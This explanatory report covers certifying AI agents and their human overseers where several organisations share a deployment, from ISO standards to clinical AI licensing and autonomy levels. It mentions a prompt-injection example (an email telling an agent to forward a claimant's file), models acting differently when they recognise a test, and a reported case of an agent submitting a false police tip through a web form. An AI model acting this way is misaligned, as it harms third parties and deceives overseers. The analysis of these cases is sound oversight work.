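# Certifying AI agents and their human overseers for deployments shared by several organisations

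## What certification means for AI agents and the people who oversee them

Certification is a third party's written statement that a person, product or organisation meets stated requirements. *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's accreditation board, INAB, lists welders, gas installers and data protection officers among the people who can be certified. Companies and governments have begun to certify AI agents and, more hesitantly, the people who supervise them. They have most to gain from certification where several organisations run agents together, because each depends on software and staff it did not choose or test.

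An agent is an AI system, made of one or more models with instructions and tools, that takes actions to carry out a task. For example, a program that drafts a letter, looks up the address and sends it is an agent, but a program that only drafts the letter is not. Researchers and companies define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") and one from Anthropic, which depends on whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. The difference matters when somebody has to write down what a certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents, doesn't define the term, so the vendor decides what counts as the agent.

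An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an agent, with the authority to refuse, correct or stop what it does. Authority matters as much as skill, because even an excellent reviewer cannot prevent a bad payment without the power to hold it back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, lists an overseer's competence, authority and responsibility separately, and a person can easily have one without the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at selected points instead, chosen according to how risky and how reversible an action is.

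When the agents, the data or the overseers come from more than one developer, company or government body, the arrangement is a multi-party deployment.

### A benefits agency with two agents

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 2,000 claims a day. Developer A's agent reads each claim and prepares a decision. Developer B's agent checks that decision against a tax authority's records and releases the payment. The agents flag 200 claims a day for one overseer to approve, and they pay the other 1,800 without human review. One decision in 100 is wrong, or 20 a day.

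If the flags were unrelated to the errors, an average of two of the day's 20 wrong decisions would reach the overseer, and the other 18 would go out as payments that nobody had looked at. Even a flawless overseer would stop only those two, and an ordinary one working an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each case. Real flags should do better than chance, but how much better depends on the agents, and the overseer can't control it.

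Four organisations have a stake in this deployment: the agency, the tax authority and the two developers. If each tested what the other three contribute, they would need 12 assessments. For *n* organisations the number is *n*(*n* − 1), so ten would need 90. If an outsider assessed each contribution once and everyone else accepted the result, four organisations would need four assessments and ten would need ten. This saving is the economic case for certificates, but neither count includes an assessment of the two agents working together.

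### From scheme to relying party

People often confuse certificates with licences, audits and accreditation. A licence is a public authority's permission to do something otherwise unlawful, such as driving. A certificate does not itself grant permission, but a law or contract can make it a condition of doing business, in which case it works much like a licence. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about the subject and judges it against requirements set beforehand. An audit may lead to a certificate, a refusal or just a report. Accreditation is a higher body's formal confirmation that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial.

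The last two meanings follow *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It classifies assessors by their interest in the outcome. If developer B tests its own agent, or hires and controls a consultant to do so, that is first-party work. If the benefits agency tests the agent, that is second-party work, because the agency wants to use it. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the agent. Only a third party's statement is a certificate, so neither developer B nor the agency can certify the agent, however careful their tests.

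Certifying that agent would work roughly as follows. A scheme owner publishes a scheme, which sets out the requirements, tests and rules under which a certifier grants, maintains and withdraws the certificate. Developer B applies. The certifier collects evidence by testing the agent and perhaps by auditing the developer's records, then reviews whether the evidence is good enough. If it decides to certify the agent, it issues a certificate with a stated scope. It then repeats some of this work at intervals, which ISO calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the agent no longer meets the requirements. An accreditation body checks the certifier but does not test the agent. Accreditation bodies have their own international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, which according to ISO has replaced two older bodies, one for accrediting certifiers and one for accrediting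 laboratories.

The relying party is an organisation that acts on a certificate it did not issue. Here that is the tax authority, which must decide whether to open its records to developer B's agent without having tested the agent.

A certificate gives the tax authority an assurance, which by ISO's definition carries no contractual or other legal guarantee. If the agent pays the wrong people, the certificate helps to explain why the authority trusted it but does not settle who bears the loss. There can also be less oversight behind a certificate than there appears to be. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory, and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. One body may both own the scheme and certify under it. Accreditation covers how competently and impartially a certifier works, not whether the scheme's requirements are demanding enough, so a certifier can apply a lenient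 scheme correctly and issue valid certificates to mediocre agents.

The chain has failed in other industries. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of certificates granted to applicants who do not comply, and of a "race to the bottom" in which low-quality certificates undermine trust in the good ones. Its remedies include removing certifiers that perform badly. It also cautions against making accreditation so strict that it excludes new certifiers with better methods, which is a concern in a field where the methods are a few years old.

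### What the four main standards govern

Three of the four standards that come up most often in this field are rules for assessment bodies. They contain no requirements for AI agents or their overseers.

ISO/IEC 17024 governs bodies that certify people. Its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), covers how such a body examines candidates, makes decisions, recertifies people and hears appeals. A certification scheme would define what an overseer of a benefits agent should be able to do, and ISO is explicit that people cannot be certified without a scheme. The new edition also has a clause on artificial intelligence, which concerns certifiers' use of AI in their own work, for instance to write exam questions. *Implementing a Locked-Down Generative AI Model to Establish Validity, Reliability, and Fairness*, from ANSI, the American standards institute, adds that an AI may not make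 the certification decision.

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17024, alternatives to certification can still be necessary for posts that involve public services or official operations. In a government deployment, the person who oversees benefit payments does this kind of work, so a civil service qualification might be more suitable than certification.

ISO/IEC 17065 plays the same role for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and it would cover an agent sold as software or as a service. The current edition is ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012). A replacement is close. *Conformity assessment* (2026), a notice of the final draft from the German standards body DIN, gives 28 October 2026 as the end of the comment period. Here too, the requirements concern the certifier's competence, consistency and impartiality, so someone else has to specify what a good agent does.

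ISO/IEC 42001 is the exception because the organisation seeking the certificate must meet the requirements itself. ISO's *Information technology* (2023) sets out an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to develop, provide or use AI responsibly. It applies to companies and public agencies of any size. ISO describes it as a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Developer A could therefore deservedly hold the certificate and still supply an agent that gets one decision in 100 wrong. Bodies that certify management systems work under another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, according to PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026).

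ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), sets rules for the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of accreditation bodies, which sit at the top of the chain. ISO confirmed the standard unchanged in 2023. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so a company that claims to be "certified by ISO" is wrong about who assessed it.

### Who or what can hold a credential

A credential is a record, often digitally signed, that a holder uses to prove its identity, certification or permissions to others. In a multi-party deployment, the holder might be the agent, the overseer or the certifier. An agent cannot apply for its own certificate, so in practice its developer applies and the certificate describes the product.

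The newest assessments for AI products come from BSI, the British standards body, which announced three on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one that tests finished applications built on language models for qualities such as correctness and toxicity, and another that certifies how well a given AI product's risks are controlled. The third prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under EU law. The applications named for the first assessment are chatbots, document search and summarising tools. Software that moves money is harder to test, because the tester has to check what it did as well as what it wrote.

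One certification for people is AI Agent Manager, an exam that the commercial certifier Certiprof sells for 150 to 250 dollars and bills as the first of its kind in the world. The syllabus runs from governance frameworks to measuring business impact. Passing shows that a candidate knows the manager's role, but an exam of this sort is unlikely to show whether they would spot a wrong benefits decision late in the working day.

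Singapore was the first country in Asia to accredit firms that test AI systems. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the government announced in May, assesses firms on technical competence, good standing and finances, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The first five firms received accreditation on 14 October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test that a firm has shown it can do. It does not certify the systems that the firm tests.

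| Scheme | Holder | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that builds or uses AI | Its policies and processes for managing AI |
| AIUC-1 | A vendor, for an agent it selects | Safety, security and other controls on that agent |
| BSI's product risk assessment | A developer, for one AI product | How well the developer controls that product's risks |
| AI Agent Manager | A person who manages agents | Knowledge shown in an exam |
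| Singapore's tester programme | A testing firm | The kinds of test it has shown it can do |

As of October 2026, no scheme appears to certify an agent and its overseer together, though a small private one could have been missed. ISO's terminology would allow such a scheme, since its list of things that can be assessed includes products, persons and organisations, "or any combination thereof". The gap probably has more to do with certifiers using separate rules and examiners for people and products.

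### Why several parties make this harder

In the benefits agency example, each party has only part of the information needed to notice that something has gone wrong. Developer A knows its model and instructions but has never seen the tax records. Developer B receives finished decisions without the reasoning behind them. The tax authority can log every query to its database but may not know what happened to the claimant. The overseer sees 200 cases, but the agents choose which ones. The agency hears from people whose payments are too low, but rarely from those whose payments are too high.

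Mistakes spread the same way. Say a claimant took a pay cut in March and the employer has not yet reported it. Developer A's agent bases its decision on the last payslip on file, which shows the old wage. Developer B's agent checks that decision against the tax record, which also shows the old wage, and releases the wrong amount. Neither agent flags the case, though each does what a certificate for it would describe. The second check could not catch the error because both figures came from the same employer.

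A change made by one organisation can also affect oversight in another. If developer A updates its model and the agents then flag 100 cases a day instead of 200, 1,900 payments a day go out unreviewed. The overseer's certificate is still valid, and the lighter workload could be mistaken for an improvement.

Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, has said that testing individual AI applications is not enough to manage some risks. He was speaking of cyber threats, as reported in CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, but the same reasoning applies to agents that hand work to one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks between agents, should keep coherent oversight across the whole chain.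 The advice is sensible where such an operator exists. Here the agency would have to take on that role and oversee two models that it did not build and probably cannot inspect.

It would also need the power to stop both agents, because an overseer with authority over only developer A's agent can refuse a decision but can't stop developer B's agent from paying out the money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, questions whether emergency shut-offs and rollbacks will always work on agents, particularly where an action is irreversible. A benefit payment is close to irreversible once the claimant has spent it on rent.

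## How certifying a person differs from certifying software

Suppose the benefits agency gives an experienced caseworker and developer A's agent the same written exam on benefit rules, and both score 90 per cent. The agency can conclude more from the caseworker's score, because it knows roughly what people who pass such exams can do and how slowly they change. It knows much less about what the score means for the agent. The agent will also decide all the claims, while each caseworker will decide only a small share.

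### Changes after the test

A caseworker who passes the exam on Friday is the same person at work on Monday, but an agent may have changed by then. Developer A could test it with one set of instructions and deliver it with another, or connect it to a new database after the exam.

People change slowly as they forget rules they seldom use and pick up habits from colleagues, so a certifier can re-examine them every few years without missing much. A fixed version of an agent doesn't forget, but its developer can replace it overnight. Even an unchanged agent can become wrong when the rules change. If parliament raises a benefit rate in April, an agent last updated in March may keep paying the old rate, whereas a caseworker would probably have heard about the change.

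The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where products change constantly and so are hard to certify, and a more detailed certificate may have to expire sooner. One remedy is to stop the changes for a while, as ANSI describes for AI that certifiers use in their own exams. The certifier keeps the model's parameters fixed during a validation study and while the model is in use, then unlocks them at planned intervals for a new study with new data. A certifier could ask the same of a benefits agent, but then developer A could not correct a fault between studies without a retest.

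### Faults shared by copies

Suppose 50 caseworkers each decide 40 of the agency's 2,000 daily claims. One of them misreads a rule that affects one claim in 100, and so gets about two claims wrong in a five-day week. If developer A's agent runs as 50 copies and misreads the same rule, it gets 100 claims wrong in that week, or 20 a day, which would account for all of the agency's daily errors.

An agency learns something new from each caseworker it examines, but if one copy of an AI agent misreads a rule, the agency learns very little more about that error by examining a second copy. Copies of a model can answer the same question differently, because most models choose their words partly at random. They still share the same tendencies, so fifty certified copies are closer to one candidate than to fifty.

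Copying also makes errors easier to correct. Developer A can fix the rule once for every copy, while the agency would have to retrain caseworkers one at a time. Twenty errors involving one rule are also easier to recognise than twenty unrelated ones, provided somebody checks the claims the agents didn't flag.

Agents from two developers can share a fault without either developer knowing. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing language models, mentions a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pre-trained ones. If developers A and B both built on the same base model, developer B's agent may approve exactly the mistakes that developer A's agent makes, which would make its check less useful than a second caseworker's. A certifier could measure this by giving both agents the same difficult claims and counting the errors they share.

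### Human exams and the abilities they leave out

An exam tests only a sample of the abilities a task requires. According to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015), most driving tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and the physical skills of driving. Examiners don't check whether a candidate can tell a child from a litter bin, because people who can pass the rest of the test can do that too. Similarly, an exam on benefit rules is unlikely to test whether a candidate notices that a payslip belongs to somebody else, or remembers an instruction from ten minutes ago. People who have the abilities an exam covers normally have these as well, but a model may not, so the examiner has to test it for them separately.

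Sühr and colleagues put the argument in statistical terms. The designers of a psychological or educational test calibrate it on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Using the test on another group requires measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. In symbols, *F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*), where *X* is the score, *ξ* the ability, *g* the group and *F* the distribution. If the equation does not hold across people and models, a caseworker and an agent with equal scores may have quite different abilities.

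Their data come from a 60-item personality questionnaire. In one item, respondents say whether they are inventive, as a sign of open-mindedness. In an earlier sample of 470 people, the link between the trait and the answer had a strength of 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). The researchers then gave the questionnaire 100 times to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In its answers, the link was only 0.25, which explains about 6 per cent of the variation, and none of the other four personality traits explained the answers well either. The researchers had to leave 18 items out of the analysis because the model's answers to them never varied.

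This is good evidence that a human test can lose its meaning when a model takes it, but weaker evidence against professional exams. The figures concern one item and an old model, and the researchers concede that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is disputable. A personality item also has no right answer, whereas a model that correctly calculates a claimant's entitlement has shown that it can do that calculation, however it works internally.

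Professional exams become a problem when people use a model's score to predict how well it will do the job. Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", and cite three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for relying on court cases that an AI had invented. Reports that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam were widely known by then, but nothing suggests that they influenced these lawyers. The case is more useful as an example of an ability that the bar exam doesn't test, which is citing only real cases. The exam has no need to test this in law graduates because they seldom invent precedents by accident.

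Sühr and colleagues accept, within limits, that standard tests rank models reliably, but a certifier also needs reliable scores, because a pass mark depends on them. When researchers rebuilt two well-known collections of test images, the order of the models stayed the same but their accuracy scores changed. An agent could therefore pass one version of an exam and fail an equivalent one. Comparisons with people are also often missing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave a human result for the same task and 305 that did not. Without a human result, nobody can tell whether an agent's score of 90 per cent is better or worse than a caseworker's.

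Software is easier to examine in other ways. Each run can start without any memory of the last, as Sühr and colleagues note, and a test can be far longer than a person could sit through. An examiner could submit the same claim 1,000 times, changing only the claimant's name, to see whether the decision changes, but a caseworker given that test would soon notice the repetition.

People and models can both behave differently when they know they are being tested. Learner drivers check their mirrors more often with an examiner beside them. A model may recognise a test from small signs, such as round sums or implausible addresses, and the examiner may never find out. If this evaluation awareness changes the agent's decisions, it can do so in every copy. Colleagues and supervisors also see how each human caseworker works on an ordinary day.

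### Discipline and responsibility

*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association for professional regulation, points out that a professional licence comes with continuing education, a disciplinary process and duties to clients. Discipline works partly because people want to keep their income and reputation. For example, a caseworker who might lose their job over careless payments has a reason to take care with every claim.

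Withdrawing an agent's certificate can take a bad agent out of service, but the threat of withdrawal does not make the agent more careful. It can only influence the developer, which may have other products and customers. The agency can also ask a caseworker to explain a decision and judge whether the answer is honest. An agent can write an explanation too, but it may not describe how the agent reached the decision. So a certificate for an agent needs a named organisation behind it that would suffer if the agent failed.

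### The case for licensing machines like people

Supporters of licensing start from the limits of ordinary product testing. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes comprehensive testing as impractical or impossible for systems that learn and so may later respond differently to the same input. Licensing authorities have always had this problem with people, and they find driving tests useful even though they don't test new drivers at every junction.

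Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot who has worked on adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that it is often unclear whether a person or a machine should be in control. She calls for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead of meaningful human control. Her argument is also attractive for the benefits agency, where 1,800 payments a day already go out without human review. Before the agent starts work, people would judge whether it is fit to pay claims. But this approach relies heavily on the exam, and an exam designed for people may not be valid for the agent.

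In 2015 Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued, as Degroat reports, that self-driving cars should have to pass a driving test because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so the cars' performance on the road would vary as people's does. They were less sure about graduated licensing, in which new drivers begin under restrictions and lose them with experience. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* gives their answer as both no and yes, since self-driving cars do not benefit from the stages as people do. Similarly, a fixed version of an agent does not improve by handling easy claims for a year. The restrictions could still be worthwhile, because the certifier learns about the agent during that year.

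More recently, Henry Liu, also at Michigan, proposed a driver's test for automated vehicles. He told Fortune (2024) that companies confident enough for large-scale deployment should find a basic competency test easy, and acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. An easy test helps keep the worst systems off the road, but it can't distinguish a good system from an adequate one.

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build public trust better than technical checklists. They could well be right, but if the exam is a poor measure of what a machine can do, its familiarity will lead people to trust the machine too much.

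### Proposals to license clinical AI

Medicine has the most detailed proposals. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) begins with how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears AI tools as medical devices. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000, mostly for narrow tasks, but a general model can interpret a laboratory result and then advise on a dose. *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Sarangi and Datta, 2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which regulators assess a defined product but harm may arise from the varying ways that clinicians and software work together.

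Bressman and colleagues would therefore treat the AI more like a clinician. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would take tests of defined competencies and then work under supervision in an accredited centre, as a doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could grant it fewer privileges than the licence allows and withdraw them if results were poor. A digital licensing board would handle complaints and could require repairs or suspend the licence. The AI would also take updated tests every year. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for high-risk work, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained independence on lower-risk tasks.

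In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel suggested a pass mark for AI in medicine. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and meet the same standard on any relevant specialty exams. After a supervised period, it would receive a licence for one setting, renewable every year or two. In a rural clinic, for instance, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe on its own.

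Bressman (2026) writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models can do well on the questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or give erratic answers. He wants models tested for those faults before deployment. Bergman's plan addresses this by making the exam only the first stage. Bergman also insists that hospitals measure results on their own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model to show that a vendor's good figures may not hold locally. The supervised period is the stronger part of the plan, if it lasts long enough.

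Utah's pilots suggest what a supervised period might look like. Since October 2026 an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels there. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards, in weekly batches, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). After that a doctor checks at least 10 per cent once a month. An AI that gets one decision in 100 wrong, like the benefits agents, would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without an error (0.99 to the power of 100). Over 500 cases the chance falls below 1 per cent. This calculation treats errors as independent and assumes that the doctor catches every one.

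Utah has signed agreements not to enforce certain rules against the companies in its pilots, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. The state has not given the app a doctor's licence. Each acne prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), told reporters that an AI practising alone should meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubts it can.

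Responsibility is the harder objection. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call liability for an AI's errors a "thorny question" and wonder whether medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, handles liability badly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the bill would license a company as a healthcare provider, and the company would automatically get a provisional licence if the state took more than 90 days to decide. A medical board can question and discipline a doctor, but under this bill software would make the decisions, and the only doctor involved, the medical director named by the company, would not automatically be professionally liable for what the AI does.

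The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* states its policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA would instead authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function and divide responsibility by authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, hospitals for how they use the system, and doctors for judgements they can meaningfully exercise. This division suits a deployment shared by several organisations better than a single licence-holder does, because it makes each party responsible for what it can change.

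Which version of the software is licensed also matters. In the plan from Bressman and colleagues, the developer would obtain the licence for the base model, according to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. Bergman, speaking about federal reviews of AI models, told Penn LDI that clinical risk arises where an institution deploys a model. The hospital privileges in the Bressman plan partly address this concern, but they rely on hospitals having the staff to test what they install.

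Emanuel expects AI to outperform clinicians at diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and he warns those who want a doctor to approve everything that human review could make results worse as models improve (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). If he is right, keeping a person in charge for the sake of accountability will make decisions somewhat less accurate. Only results from practice, not a high exam score, can settle whether he is right about a given AI.

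### Separate approvals for machine, person and operator

Aviation regulators approve the aircraft's design, the pilot and the airline separately. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly distinguishes between the self-driving vehicle, the "user-in-charge" (a person on board who must be ready to take over) and the licensed operator of journeys that have no user-in-charge.

| Approval | What it covers | What it leaves to the others |
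|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Safety of the design | The pilot's skill and the airline's maintenance |
| Pilot's licence | Ability to fly | Faults in the design and the airline's procedures |
| Air operator certificate | The airline's training, maintenance and procedures | Approval of the design and the pilot's basic qualification |
| UK vehicle authorisation | The vehicle's ability to drive itself safely and legally | A person's response to a request to take over, and the running of a fleet |
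| Driving licence of a user-in-charge | Ability to drive after taking over | How the vehicle drives itself |
| UK operator licence | Running journeys with no user-in-charge | The vehicle's fitness to drive itself |

In US naval aviation, the approvals of an aircraft and its pilot rely on each other. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that officials who clear an aircraft for flight certify that it is safe when a qualified pilot flies it. They assess the aircraft by engineering methods, whereas a commanding officer qualifies the pilot largely on trust, above all trust in the pilot's decisions when something abnormal happens. Costello and Adams (2023) write in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* that current standards depend on a human with overall responsibility for the aircraft. If the navy replaces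 the pilot with software, somebody has to find out whether the software can make the right decisions in abnormal situations, because the aircraft's clearance never covered them.

The British Act deals with responsibility in more detail. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but keeps a driver's other duties, such as insurance. Before the full regime takes effect, companies can apply to run commercial pilots without a safety driver. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), they need vehicle approval and registration, a special order for the vehicle and a listing under an earlier Act on automated vehicles.

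If the benefits agency copied this arrangement, each agent would need a certificate with a responsible developer behind it, the overseer would need a personal certificate, and the agency itself would need approval as the operator. Operator approval is easy to forget, but even if the overseer is competent and the agent flags the right cases, 200 cases a day may be too many for one person. Airlines work under limits on pilots' hours, which a pilot's licence could not enforce by itself. The agency would need a similar limit on cases per overseer.

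It would also need a rule for handing over control. Under the British Act, the user-in-charge keeps immunity for a set period after the vehicle signals for them to take over, to give them time to respond. For the agency, that would mean holding a flagged payment until the overseer decides, and making developer B responsible if its agent releases the money first.

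## Defining what a certificate covers and setting the tiers

Before anyone can test developer B's agent, someone has to write down what its certificate will cover. The certificate could cover the model, the whole agent, the agent's permissions or one particular use.

Certifying the model would be cheapest, because many agents run on the same few models. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Certificates for those three would cover most of that market, but they would not help the tax authority tell developer B's agent from a shopping assistant that runs on the same model. A certificate for the whole agent would also cover its instructions and tools, while one for permissions would cover what the agent may do, whichever model runs it. A certificate for a single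 use, such as paying one benefit at one agency, is the most informative but also the most expensive, because each new customer needs another.

### One model, two email agents

In *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary on a company blog, Brinsa (2026) argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. He compares two systems that can run on the same model: an assistant that drafts emails for review, and an agent that may send them, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems.

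Suppose the model puts another claimant's details in one letter in 100, and a caseworker who reads the drafts catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The drafting agent then lets through one bad letter in 1,000 and the sending agent one in 100, although both would get the same score on a test of the model. The difference grows if somebody attacks the agents. An incoming email might contain hidden instructions to forward a claimant's file to a stranger (prompt injection). The drafting agent would leave an odd draft for the caseworker to delete, but the sending agent could send the file.

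So Brinsa is right that certifying the model alone is not enough. The drafting agent is safer than the sending agent only because a caseworker reviews its drafts. If the caseworker starts approving drafts unread, the drafting agent becomes a sending agent in practice, even though its model and its permissions on paper haven't changed. The controls in the certified combination therefore have to include the human review and a realistic workload for the reviewer.

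Certifying combinations also costs more. A developer that sells one model with three sets of tools and four sets of permissions to five customers has 60 combinations to certify. The certifier could test the model once and then test only what each combination adds. Certifying permissions alone would be simpler still, but it would miss some errors. A limit that software enforces, such as writing only to the address on file, holds for any model, but a weak model can still send the wrong letter to that address.

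Permissions need careful wording too. Brinsa recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5, told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about a killing through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. It is safer to list what an agent may do and have software refuse everything else.

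### The scope statement

A certificate's scope statement names the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, environment and tasks that the certificate covers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a formal version with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules that must always hold, applicable regulations and the level of autonomy. In its example, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag suspicious transactions, file reports and escalate cases, but may not approve loans or execute trades. A digital signature would tie the certificate to particular versions of the agent's code, its model and the formal description of its industry's rules, so changing any of them would invalidate the certificate. Tuan and Sanyal ran experiments on generating test scenarios but did not test whether a certificate can meet these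 requirements in practice.

A scope statement for developer B's agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible company | Developer B |
| Version | Exact versions of the model, code and instructions |
| Tasks | Checking and paying monthly claims for one benefit, excluding appeals and back payments |
| Tools and data | Read-only access to tax records; the agency's payment system |
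| Permitted actions | Look up a claimant with an open claim, flag a claim, or pay the decided amount to the account on file |
| Environment | Up to 2,000 claims a day from a named version of developer A's agent |
| Human control | Flagged payments wait for the overseer, who can also stop all payments |
| Tier | The grade and the name of the scale |
| Assumptions | Tax records no more than a month old; benefit rules as they stood at the test |

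The assumptions belong in the certificate, even though they don't describe the agent, because the test results depend on them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets. If markets then collapse, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply, and the agent should lose some of its authority although it hasn't changed. The same would be true of developer B's agent if a breakdown at the tax authority left the records three months old. Shajari has tried his system for adjusting authority only in simulated trading.

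The tax authority could not fill in these fields from public documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each agent, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The tax authority would have to require the information in its contracts with both developers.

### Levels named after the user's role

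*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the best-known tiers for an agent's independence. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, for example to find a rule. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans with the agent, does part of the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the agent leads the work and the user is a consultant, who can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity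 logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. Developer A's agent sends claims to developer B's agent, so A's agent is the user of B's agent. "User as an approver" could therefore describe payments that one agent approves for another. A relying party would probably take the phrase to mean human approval, so there is good reason for a certificate to name the approver.

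Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and environment. A third party, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would issue it. The developer would give the third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. This resembles a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The third party would then run private tests, including some that measure how much help the agent needs from a user. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, and other developers and agents could read it before deciding how to work with the agent.

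This is still a proposal, and the paper reports no trial. People could also easily overestimate the certificate, because a ceiling on independence is evidence of restraint but little evidence of quality. For example, an agent that asks its user about everything could meet a level 3 ceiling and still give poor advice on benefits.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one that only does arithmetic run unattended. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, where they compare the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval.

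They complain that the five levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or how much damage its failure would cause. In the ExxonMobil procedure, reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. They then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable, and if even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

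Autonomy is hardest to separate from capability at level 4. A developer can instruct an agent to ask before any consequential action, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails and ran commands on their own but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. A developer could design such an agent for level 4 and get behaviour closer to level 5.

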